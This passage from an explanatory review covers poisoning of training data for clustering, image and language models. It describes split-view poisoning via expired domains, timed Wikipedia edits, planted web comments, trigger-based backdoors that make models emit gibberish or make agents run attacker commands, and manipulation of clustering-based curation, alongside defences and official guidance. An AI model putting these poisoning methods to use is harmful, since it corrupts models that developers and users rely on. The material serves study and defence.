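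Saha and colleagues had earlier tried distillation without a clean teacher. They trained a new network to imitate the poisoned one using only clean images, so it never saw the square. With a quarter of the original amount of data, the number of triggered images in the wrong category fell from 1,683 to 38, while accuracy on clean images fell from 50.1 to 44.6 per cent. With a twentieth of the data, accuracy was 32.1 per cent. An operator using this method has to either collect more trusted images or accept worse features.

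An operator who cannot retrain the network can compare it with others. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that large networks trained separately tend to represent the same images as similar. Its software learns how a suspect network's embeddings normally relate to those of several trusted networks, and flags an image whose embeddings don't fit that relationship. It needs neither labels nor examples of poisoned images. But it needs trusted networks that don't share the backdoor, and the publicly available ones the paper suggests, such as CLIP, were also trained on huge collections of images, some of them taken from the web.

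## From 2023: supply-chain attacks on large unlabelled collections

Saha and colleagues, like others who poisoned embeddings, put altered images directly into their own copies of the training data. A real attacker has to get them into a collection that somebody else assembles. VirusTotal accepts uploads from anyone, but the maintainers of a web-scale collection choose what to take from billions of pages. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two ways an outsider could be reasonably sure of getting poisoned data into such a collection.

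### Pictures that change after the list comes out

LAION-400M is a list of web addresses and captions for 408 million images. Storage costs, privacy and copyright make the images themselves hard to distribute, so each user downloads them from the original websites. Whoever controls a website at the time of download decides what the user receives, even if the maintainers saw something harmless when they made the list. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this "split-view poisoning".

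People rent domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and every address under it, so an attacker does not need to break into a website. Carlini and colleagues looked for expired domains in ten collections in 2022 and checked which were for sale. The table shows what an attacker could control for $1,000. The last two columns give minimums.

| Collection | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
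|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

Older collections have lost a larger share of their addresses, but an attacker can control far more images per dollar in the large recent ones. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of any of the ten collections, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000 images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already lapsed.

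The attack affects only people who download the images after an attacker buys the domain. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each collection and logged the requests, returning error messages instead of pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested the effect on a model that matches images with captions. Someone who buys domains can change the pictures but not the captions on the list, so they looked for captions that already contained a chosen word, such as "apple". In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced the pictures for 1,000 of those captions with a single unrelated picture. Training then moved that picture's embedding towards the word. This worked for six of the ten words they tried. In a second test, they used captions marked as unsafe in the list, and a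 safety filter then flagged nine out of ten harmless pictures. Each target required replacing the pictures for 0.00025 per cent of the collection.

Carlini and colleagues did not cluster the embeddings. If the unrelated picture ended up among pictures of apples, a clustering algorithm would group it with them, much as the altered 3s joined the 6s in 2013. That would hide one chosen item, but it is weak evidence that an attacker could merge or split whole groups, because many other pictures would also have to move.

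They found no sign that anyone had already used the attack. In CC-3M, one domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, but its new owner was a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they could check only a sample of domains, because about 183 million images had changed since the release. Among so many harmless changes, a few thousand malicious ones would be hard to spot.

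Six collections, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, now publish a fingerprint of each image, and the most popular download program can reject images that no longer match their fingerprints. Three large collections that came out after the first version of the paper still had no fingerprints.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia contains its own text, and its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But people who train models download snapshots, which Wikipedia produced twice a month when Carlini and colleagues studied them. If a malicious edit is present when the snapshot software reaches the page, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor soon removes it from the live site.

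The software copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict from earlier snapshots when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues used this timing and 18 months of records on how fast editors reversed changes to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2, partly because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots.

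The researchers calculated these figures from records and made no edits themselves. They acknowledge that limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5 per cent. They told Wikimedia researchers about the weakness and suggested copying articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot until trusted editors had time to correct it.

### Comments on other people's pages

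Language models get most of their training text from much less orderly sources than Wikipedia. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067 per cent. Fingerprints cannot protect an archive like Common Crawl from text that was malicious when the crawler first collected it.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who posts comments on websites that belong to other people. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted simulated comments into stored copies of pages and followed them through the steps that turn a crawl into training data. Comment sections appeared on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 pages. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments,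 and filters for language and quality then kept 5.5 per cent of the pages concerned. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 per cent. A filter that removes duplicate documents made no difference, probably because each comment sits on a different page.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the collection. Most attempts fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments, although the estimate ignores spam protection, which would block some of them. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to poison that much.

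Online advertisements turned out to be useless for poisoning, although they also let outsiders put content on other people's pages. They load separately, after the page itself, so Common Crawl's copy contains only an empty space.

Graf and colleagues then trained language models on text with planted claims that favoured one company over a rival. Without poisoning, their largest model preferred the favoured company in 52.5 per cent of test questions. This rose to 71.5 per cent when the claims made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, and to 63.7 per cent when they made up only 0.001 per cent. Further training on clean conversations removed most of the effect. The largest model then preferred the company in about 54 per cent of questions at either poisoning level, compared with 51.3 per cent without poisoning.

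The same steps can be used to judge public campaigns that urge people to publish misleading material for AI crawlers. The number of pages a campaign puts online measures only its effort. Crawlers may miss the pages, filters may discard them, and later training may weaken what the model learned from them. A chatbot that repeats a planted claim may have found it in a web search rather than learned it in training. To show that a campaign had poisoned a model, researchers would have to compare that model with a similar one trained without the material, which outsiders usually can't do.

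### Why 250 documents can be enough

The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and random word fragments, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the poisoned share fell from 0.0035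 per cent of the text for the smallest model to 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

In a second experiment, a model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step was less efficient, and Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to be updated on poisoned examples a certain number of times in succession. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

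A harder goal seems to take more poisoned text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on its user's computer. They poisoned the initial training text and kept all later training clean. In one test, poisoned documents made up 0.1 per cent of the text and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. Their largest agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test requests.

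The average was only 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a string of rare characters. In one series of runs with that trigger, reducing the poison from 0.1 to 0.0005 per cent lowered the success rate from 20.0 to 1.4 per cent. The smaller share was still 2,500 documents, ten times the number that Souly and colleagues had needed for gibberish. All the models in these tests trained on the same amount of text, so the results can't show whether a larger collection would require more poisoned documents or the same number.

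The two 2026 papers also differ on the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better through later training, whereas Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the planted preference. This may be because the attacks planted different things, a fixed command after a trigger in the first case and a mild preference for one company in the second, but neither group tested both.

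### What a larger collection does to a clustering attack

The number of planted points an attacker needs to corrupt a clustering depends on what the algorithm computes, so we can't conclude that 250 are enough to corrupt every clustering.

With single linkage, the number of bridge points needed to merge two groups depends on the gap between them and the cut, not on their size. If one point is enough, adding 250 copies of it would have no further effect, whereas a language model learns from each repetition. A larger collection can still make the attack harder if the operator lowers the cut as the data grows.

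How far poisoned points move a cluster's mean depends on their share of the cluster. Suppose a k-means cluster has 1,000 genuine points and an attacker plants 250 more at one spot, a distance of 1 from its centre. If no points switch clusters, the centre moves by 250/1,250, or 0.2. With 20,000 genuine points, the same 250 move it by only 0.012, and the attacker would need 5,000 to move it by 0.2. Souly and colleagues also increased their clean data about 20-fold, but still needed only 250 poisoned documents.

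Deep clustering combines both kinds of calculation, because a network learns the embeddings through repeated exposure and then forms groups from them. Zifeng Zhou and colleagues varied the poisoned share but not the size of each collection, so their experiments do not show which matters more. But even 650 poisoned images did little harm on ImageNet-10, so an attack may need many more than 250, at least for that model and trigger.

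### Clusters that choose the training data

Poisoned collections also matter for clustering because developers now use it to select training data. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) warns that such automated selection is vulnerable to poisoning when it relies on unverified outside sources. The planted clusters in the following examples are hypothetical, and their effects are inferred from how the selection rules work.

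Clustering is also used to remove near-duplicates. A program such as SemDeDup groups images by their embeddings and discards all but one of any very similar images within a group. Suppose images less than 0.5 apart count as duplicates, and the program keeps the one farther from the group's centre. In a group with images at 6, 7 and 8, all three survive. If an attacker plants an image at 8.4, the centre moves to 7.35, and the program keeps the planted image and discards the genuine one at 8. This takes only one planted image, regardless of the collection's size.

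Removing duplicates also makes some attacks harder, because it would discard most copies of a repeated image. An attacker who needs the model to see the poison many times then has to vary it. Hu and colleagues spread their poisoned documents over 10,000 topics in up to 50 writing styles, though their aim was to help the backdoor work in new situations.

Which images count as duplicates depends on the embedding model. *Less Is More* (2026) compared ways of cutting a satellite image archive to 1 per cent of its size. When SemDeDup used embeddings from a general image model, a network trained on the remaining images was 0.8 points worse at outlining objects than one trained on the full archive. With embeddings from UniverSat, it was 1.5 points better. Nobody had tampered with either model. A backdoored model could make unrelated pictures with the same trigger look like duplicates, causing SemDeDup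 to delete all but one. This would mostly remove the attacker's own pictures, unless the trigger also appeared in genuine pictures, as a newspaper's logo would.

### How balancing can favour a planted cluster

A second use of clustering is to balance web collections, which contain huge numbers of pictures of popular subjects and very few of others. *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* (Vo, Khalidov and colleagues, 2024) proposed applying k-means repeatedly to build a hierarchy of clusters, then sampling evenly from them. Networks trained on the balanced data outperformed those trained on the raw data for web images, satellite images and text. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a large image model, used this method to select 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts.

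*DINOv3* built another part of its training data by retrieval, in which software searches the web for images similar to trusted ones. An attacker who knew the trusted images could make lookalikes for the software to find.

According to *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026), balancing by cluster effectively gives rare subjects more weight. A planted cluster would gain weight in the same way. Suppose a collection has 99 genuine clusters of 10,000 images each, and an attacker adds 1,000 images that form their own cluster. The planted images make up 0.1 per cent of the collection. If the operator takes 1,000 images from every cluster, the sample includes all the planted images, and they make up 1 per cent of it. A random sample of the same size would include only about 100 of them.

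The gain requires the planted images to form a separate cluster, which depends on how many clusters the operator asks for and how far apart the images lie. A cluster also can't supply more images than it contains. Chen (2025), in *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, found that a balanced sample of microscope images remained uneven because the smallest clusters ran out of images. In a hierarchy, the result also depends on the level from which the operator samples, since sampling evenly across broad groups can still be very uneven across the smaller groups inside them.

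An attacker could instead crowd out a genuine subject by adding lookalikes to its cluster. The effect depends on the lookalikes' share of that cluster. Adding 10,000 lookalikes to 10,000 genuine images would take up about half of the cluster's 1,000 places, although the lookalikes would make up only 1 per cent of the whole collection.

The software that selects text for specialised language models has a different weak point. *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered-Importance Sampling* (2024) describes a hierarchy in which each cluster divides into 64 smaller ones. To keep these similar in size while it learns their centres, the software caps each at 2.2 per cent of the examples in a training step. If a cluster exceeds the cap, its examples are randomly divided between it and the smallest cluster. An average cluster holds 1.6 per cent, so an attacker could push it over the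 cap with planted documents making up about 0.65 per cent of the examples. Some of the cluster's genuine documents would then help to set the centre of an unrelated cluster.

### Clusters that people read

Clustering can also help people summarise large amounts of text. A government department with 20,000 public comments on a proposal might group them by topic and read a few from each group. Someone who submitted 500 differently worded versions of one argument could create a topic that looked like a widespread concern, or hide another argument by mixing it with unrelated points.

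The closest experiments are by Cinà and colleagues and Villani and colleagues, who attacked the clustering of newsgroup posts. Neither team wrote new posts or checked what a reader would have concluded from the clusters.

A company that runs a chatbot can group conversations in the same way to look for misuse that no single conversation reveals. An attacker with many accounts could create a group of alarming but harmless conversations to waste reviewers' time, as in the "confidence attack" on AnDarwin. Hiding real misuse would work more like the fake lookups against Pleiades. If an attacker adds 950 harmless conversations on similar subjects to a group of 50 harmful ones, a reviewer who reads ten at random has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones.

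Unlike someone who collects web pages, the company knows which account sent each conversation, so it can count accounts instead of conversations and check whether a new group comes from just a few people.

### From the collector to the next update

Attacks at the source, such as buying domains or planting comments, need no access to the operator's systems. Later stages have fewer entry points, but an attacker who gains access there can do more.

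Carlini and colleagues assumed that the people who maintain the lists are honest and that nobody has tampered with the programs that download the images. An attacker who took over a maintainer's account could also change captions, add addresses or give different lists to different users. A tampered download program could swap images as they arrive. Either attack would bypass the fingerprints if the attacker could replace them too.

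Whoever hosts a finished collection can alter it for everyone who downloads it afterwards. This would be especially useful for attacking clustering when the host also distributes precomputed embeddings, as LAION-400M's maintainers did. Anyone who could edit the embeddings file could write in the numbers for a bridge point directly, without making a real item to match them. An operator could detect the change by recomputing some of the embeddings from the images.

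Attackers can also poison the embedding model, because many operators download one instead of training their own. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), describes a comparable risk for coding agents, in which poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead an agent to run malicious code. The report concerns post-training, when developers adapt a general model to particular tasks. Hu and colleagues had assumed that this stage was clean.

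Post-training uses much less data than pretraining, but an attacker does not necessarily need fewer poisoned examples. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned language models, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

When its trigger appears, a poisoned coding agent does something visible, such as running a command, whereas a poisoned embedding model would only return different numbers, and the operator would see slightly different groups. Testing the model beforehand might not reveal the poisoning. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that backdoored language models behave normally under almost all conditions. The poisoned clustering models on ImageNet-10 behaved the same way.

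Finally, an attack may take effect only when the operator updates the clustering with new data. The operator can keep the old cluster centres and assign each new item to the nearest one. Planted items then can't move the clusters, but a new subject can't form its own cluster either. If the operator clusters everything again, both new subjects and planted items can form clusters. Some operators will compromise by letting the centres move a little with each batch. That would expose them to the kind of gradual attack that Rubinstein and colleagues used against network detectors.

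## Finding and limiting poisoned data without labels

Without labels, an operator cannot test whether a clustering is correct, but can test whether it depends on a few points or a single supplier, whether it agrees with the known identities of some items, and whether its groups make sense to a person who inspects them. The table shows which of an attacker's four aims each check can reveal.

| Check | Merging groups | Splitting a group | Hiding an item | Creating a group |
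|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal quality score | Rarely | Sometimes | No | No |
| Re-clustering random subsets | If very few points cause it | If very few points cause it | Rarely | No |
| Leaving out one source at a time | If one source causes it | If one source causes it | Rarely | If one source supplies it |
| Small trusted set | In groups it covers | In groups it covers | No | No |
| Human review | If someone opens the group | If someone compares the parts | Rarely | If someone opens the group |

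Internal scores, such as the average silhouette, are the easiest check to run but also the weakest. For the points 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, splitting {0, 1, 2} into {0, 1} and {2} lowers the average silhouette from 0.77 to 0.45, so an operator who tracks the score might notice. But planting a new group at 20, 21 and 22 raises it from 0.77 to 0.82. If a bridge point merges everything into one group, the silhouette is undefined, because there is no other group to measure distances to. In a collection with thousands of groups, merging two would hardly change the average.

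### Leaving out one source at a time

Suppose ten sources each supply 100 of a collection's 1,000 items. Almost all the items form two dense groups, one between 0 and 2 and the other between 6 and 8, and every source has items throughout both. One source has also planted five points at 4. The operator uses single linkage with a cut of 2.5, so the planted points link the two groups into one cluster.

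The operator now clusters the collection ten times, leaving out a different source each time. Nine runs still produce a single group, but the run without the dishonest source produces two. This shows the operator that two groups had been merged and that the merger depends on that source.

Random subsets are less reliable, because the groups separate only if a subset happens to leave out every bridge point. If a run leaves out 100 random items, the chance of that is

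(100/1000) × (99/999) × (98/998) × (97/997) × (96/996) ≈ 0.000009

or about 1 in 110,000. The table gives the chance that at least one of ten runs separates the groups.

| Bridge points, all from one source | Leaving out each source in turn | Leaving out a random tenth | Leaving out a random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100% | 9.5% | 94% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.009% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | Almost 0 | 0.9% |

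Removing half the data works better than removing a tenth, but it also leaves fewer points in the genuine clusters, so small ones may break up or disappear.

According to NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, Cretu and colleagues proposed the first procedure for cleaning unlabelled data. They trained several models on different subsets of network packets and relied on a majority vote among the models. The vote helps only if the poison has affected a minority of them.

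An attacker who can submit data through all ten sources defeats the source test by planting one point at 4 through each, because nine bridge points remain whichever source the operator leaves out. Two sources are enough to defeat a test that leaves out one at a time. The operator could instead leave out each of the 45 pairs of sources, or each of the 252 sets of five, but if every source carries a bridge point, the bridge disappears only when no data are left.

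The test can also flag an honest source. For example, one regional collector may be the only one to have seen a program halfway between two malware families. If the families separate when that collector's files are removed, the merger depends on those files, but they may still be genuine, so someone has to examine them.

Sources also need to be independent. Antivirus companies swap samples, so a planted file that reaches one company may arrive at another through several partners, and leaving out one partner would remove only one copy. An operator can reduce this problem by recording where each file first appeared and treating all later copies as coming from that source.

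The same records can reveal a group created by an attacker. If ten sources contribute equally and sample the same population, the chance that all items in a group of ten come from one source is 10 × 0.1¹⁰, or one in a billion. Real sources often specialise, so a group from one source is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove poisoning.

### Known items and human review

An operator can check a clustering against a small trusted set of files whose families analysts have verified. If two files from different families land in one cluster, either something has merged the families or the clustering was already poor. However, a small set can reveal only a few of the possible mergers. If a collection contains 1,000 families and analysts have verified files from ten of them, those files can reveal mergers between only 45 of the 499,500 possible pairs of families. Verifying files from 500 families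 would still cover only a quarter of the pairs.

Splits are easier to catch. If an attack divides a family in half and the operator has five verified files from it, there is a 94 per cent chance that those files land on both sides of the split. But the operator cannot use verified files to detect a group the attack created, because none of them belongs to it, and an attacker who knows which families the verified files cover can target other families.

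Human reviewers can examine groups that trusted files do not cover, but they need a shortlist. An operator can make one by comparing each new clustering with the previous one and picking out groups that contain large parts of two older groups, or no older items. Under single linkage, the software can also show the reviewer the points that hold a merged group together, such as those at 4.

A split is harder to see because each part may look like a good group, so the reviewer has to compare each part with its neighbours. A hidden item causes no visible change, so it would rarely reach the shortlist. A slow attack would also rarely reach it if each update changes too little to attract attention.

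The number of groups is also a problem. The structural fingerprint that van Liebergen and colleagues used on a year of VirusTotal files produced about 4 million groups with more than one file, or roughly 11,000 a day. At ten minutes per group, checking them would take about 230 people working eight-hour days. An attacker could make this worse by creating harmless groups that look alarming, as in the "confidence attack" on AnDarwin.

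### Using clustering to find poison

Clustering can also be used to detect poisoned data. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) looked for poisoned examples in a classifier's training data. In one of their attacks, an attacker adds an image of a sticky note to pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs. The network learns to give these pictures the same label as real speed-limit signs, but using different features. This difference appears in its activations, the numbers that its last hidden layer produces for each picture.

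The method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Record its activations for every training example.
3. Sort the examples by label.
4. Reduce the activations to ten numbers per example, and use k-means to divide the examples under each label into two groups.
5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

With 10 per cent of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, the method grouped 99.97 per cent of images correctly, compared with 58.6 per cent for clustering the raw images. On traffic signs and film reviews, it separated poisoned from clean examples perfectly.

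K-means divides every class in two, even a clean one, so the last step determines how much good data the operator loses. In the clean classes that Chen and colleagues examined, the smaller group contained 30 to 47 per cent of the examples. An operator who always discarded the smaller group would lose all of these good examples.

The silhouette score only partly separated poisoned classes from clean ones. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11, and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. A threshold of 0.12, chosen with hindsight, would have caught eight of the ten poisoned classes without flagging any clean ones. One class of traffic signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

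Retraining was more reliable. Chen and colleagues removed a suspect group, trained a new network on the rest, and used it to classify the removed examples. Clean examples mostly received their original labels, while poisoned ones mostly received the label of the class they came from. This worked in all their tests, but it needs labels and a full training run for each group checked.

They also gave reviewers summaries of each group, including average images, mosaics of small pictures and lists of common words. Among supposedly negative film reviews, the main words in the poisoned group included "good", "fun" and the trigger. Similar summaries could help reviewers with unlabelled groups too.

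### Poison in spoken commands

Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues relied less on labels in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2023, reposted 2026). They used 85,511 one-second recordings of spoken words. The simulated attacker added a faint clap to about 5,400 recordings of miscellaneous words and relabelled them as "left".

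Because the labels were suspect, Thebaud and colleagues trained a network on the recordings alone and grouped its embeddings into 1,000 clusters. They gave each cluster the most common label among its members and discarded every recording whose label differed from its cluster's. They then used the remaining data to find features that separated the words better, and clustered all the recordings again.

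The table compares this method with two earlier ones and with throwing away recordings at random. Spectral signatures, one of the earlier methods, scores examples by analysing how a poisoned network's features vary together. Attack success is the percentage of clap-containing test recordings that the final classifier labelled "left".

| Method | Poison removed (%) | Clean data removed (%) | Attack success (%) |
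|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 99.75 |
| Random removal | 29.78 | 30.04 | 99.51 |
| Activation clustering | 4.23 | 24.39 | 99.26 |
| Spectral signatures | 70.27 | 43.29 | 99.51 |
| Label-free embeddings, one pass | 99.57 | 7.42 | 1.72 |
| Label-free embeddings, two passes | 99.72 | 5.50 | 0.25 |

Activation clustering did worse than random removal because it discarded clean recordings at nearly six times the rate of poisoned ones. Spectral signatures removed 70 per cent of the poisoned recordings, but this did not help either, because about 1,600 remained and a few dozen were enough for the attack. The two-pass method left about 15 poisoned recordings.

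The software also removed about 4,400 clean recordings. Even without an attack, it discarded 5.45 per cent of the data, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.56 to 93.76 per cent. The loss dropped to 0.26 per cent if the software removed recordings only from the class with the most suspects. But this assumes that the attacker has targeted a single class. In one test, the software picked the wrong class and the attack succeeded 97.53 per cent of the time.

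A louder clap defeated the two-pass method. With the clap at half volume instead of a tenth, the software removed only 0.02 per cent of the poison, about one recording, and the attack succeeded 99.51 per cent of the time. Thebaud and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The method probably failed because the loud clap pulled the poisoned recordings into their own clusters, where "left" was the majority label and every recording passed the vote.

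Activation clustering works when poisoned examples form a separate group, unlike the majority vote, which needs them to stay among clean examples that have a different label. In general, clustering can find poison only if the poison differs from clean data in the way the method is designed to detect. An attacker who knows the method can try to avoid creating that difference.

### When poison does not stand apart

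*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives a single-pixel trigger as a case where poisoned and clean images do not separate well. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on triggers that work on ordinary networks without poisoning. The silhouette scores of clean sets and sets containing triggers overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher.

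NIST also reports that activation clustering failed against poisoned malware classifiers when the attacker left the labels correct. An attacker who uploads files to a shared collection and lets antivirus scanners label them is in a similar position. Cleaning the data works better when the attacker controls a large share of it, so an attacker can poison less of it and accept a less successful attack in return for a lower chance of detection.

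Later methods relax some of these conditions. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) describes a method that takes a typical example from each cluster and adds its features to clean examples. If the network then misclassifies them, the cluster is probably poisoned. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, reduced attack success to below 1 per cent in 134 of 165 tests, but also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two percentage points.

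All these defences protect classifiers and use labels at some stage. Mohus and Li list activation clustering among the defences that are unsuitable for generative models, and *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* warns that defences built for labelled data do not carry over directly to deep clustering. An operator could replace the labels with cluster assignments, but poisoning may already have changed those. Bridge points add to the difficulty because attackers place them close to genuine points on both sides.

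NIST cites a more basic limit from Khaddaj and colleagues, who showed that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data without assumptions about the attack. They could find backdoors by assuming that the trigger was the strongest feature. In clustering, the equivalent difficulty is telling a small genuine cluster from a planted one, which trimming cannot do.

### What controls on the data's path can prove

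Since inspection can miss poison, operators also try to control how data reach them. Each control establishes something narrower than honesty.

| Control | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one that produced the hash | Whether that file was honest |
| Signed snapshot | Somebody with the signing key approved this version | Whether that person checked it, or stole the key |
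| Provenance record | Which steps people recorded, and in what order | Whether the entries are true |
| Limit per contributor | No account supplies more than a set amount | How many accounts one person has |
| Delayed ingestion | The operator held the data for a set time before use | Whether anybody examined them meanwhile |
| Removing a source and re-clustering | How the groups look without that source | Whether other sources carry the same poison |

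LAION-400M's maintainers now publish hashes, which are short codes that software computes from files. In practice, any change to a file produces a different hash, so somebody who buys an expired domain can't swap the pictures unnoticed. But a picture that was already malicious when the maintainers computed its hash will pass every later hash check.

The check also rejects harmless changes. By the time Carlini and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a user who discarded every changed image would have lost about 45 per cent of the list.

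Signatures and provenance records help an operator trace poison to whoever supplied it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a signed record that people can add to but not alter. Anyone who edits the data signs the new version, and developers check the database's certificate before each training run. A signature does not show that a file is clean, so if a contributor signs a planted file, the record will preserve both the file and the signature. The agencies similarly note that content credentials, which are signed details of a media file's origin and edits, do not show whether the content is true.

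Limits on how much each contributor can submit work well when an attack depends on volume. If each account may submit ten comments to a public consultation, an attacker who wants to plant 500 needs 50 accounts. These limits offer little protection against bridge points. In the collection of 1,000 items, a limit of 1 per cent would allow ten items per account, twice as many as the five-point bridge required.

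Delaying the use of new data helps when somebody will correct it in the meantime, as Wikipedia's editors do. A malware feed has no such editors, and holding files back would slow analysts down when a new family is spreading. Delay also doesn't stop an attacker who owns an expired domain, because they can wait it out.

An operator can remove a source only if every item, including copies and altered versions, still has a record of where it came from. How long re-clustering takes depends on the algorithm. With the crude method that van Liebergen and colleagues used on a year of files, re-clustering ten times, leaving out a different source each time, would take about six days. Conventional hierarchical clustering would be far too slow.

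If the source of the poisoned items also supplied training data for the embedding model, removing those items from the clustering is not enough. The operator also has to retrain or repair the model, for example by distillation, because any backdoor it learned will keep distorting the distances between items.

### Official guidance

NIST's taxonomy covers poisoning in every type of learning, including learning without labels, and its examples include the attacks on drifting detectors and on malware clustering. NIST says that attacks which damage a whole model can usually be detected through ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy and recall. However, these measures require correct answers, so the advice does not help an operator whose collection has no labels. For large web collections, NIST recommends checking downloads against published hashes and warns that finding poisoned data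 in such collections may be very difficult.

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners deals more directly with outside data. The agencies advise users not to assume that web-scale collections are clean, and they advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data to avoid it until there are better ways to establish trust. They call filtering a "best-effort endeavor". They also suggest using an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also exclude rare genuine material.

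The guidance has no separate rules for unlabelled data, and three of its recommendations are less safe for clustering. It treats gradual change as a likely sign of natural drift and abrupt change as a likely sign of attack, but the attack on the Abilene traffic detector worked better when it was gradual. A group of planted samples can also look like a new type of malware, which the guidance lists as a cause of drift.

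The agencies also recommend adding clean data to dilute a small amount of poison. This reduces the pull of planted points on a k-means centre, but a bridge between two clusters may still join them however much data is added. The advice predates the experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which extra clean text gave language models little protection.

Their third recommendation is to remove duplicates, possibly by clustering. An attacker can influence that step too, as in the example where a planted image made the software discard a genuine one.

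The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published further guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries. The revised version, published in New Zealand as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), is more precise about hashes, saying that they cannot reveal changes made before publication. It advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems until they have tested the data, and says that prevention is often more effective than detection.

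The revised guidance also recommends training models on different datasets or subsets and investigating any whose results stand out, which is the same idea as leaving out one source at a time. The agencies warn that this may cost too much for low-risk uses. They add that comparing data with a reference set is worthless if the reference set is also poisoned, which applies equally to an operator's trusted set.

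### Evidence of use and effect

There is less evidence that operators use these defences than that the defences are available. Chen and colleagues released activation clustering in IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in 2018, but its release does not show how many companies run it on their data. The NCSC-NZ edition notes that it can be hard to verify how well the growing range of security tools works.

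The revised guidance also states that attackers are already poisoning AI training data and that research from 2025 found several victims, but it doesn't name the attackers or the victims. NIST gives examples, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and ransomware variants on a virus-sharing platform. In all three, attackers relied on the system continuing to learn from new data. None of these accounts measures how much poison a hash check, a provenance record or a delay would have stopped.

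Published hashes are the most clearly adopted defence, but they protect only users who turn on hash checking, and some large collections still lack them.
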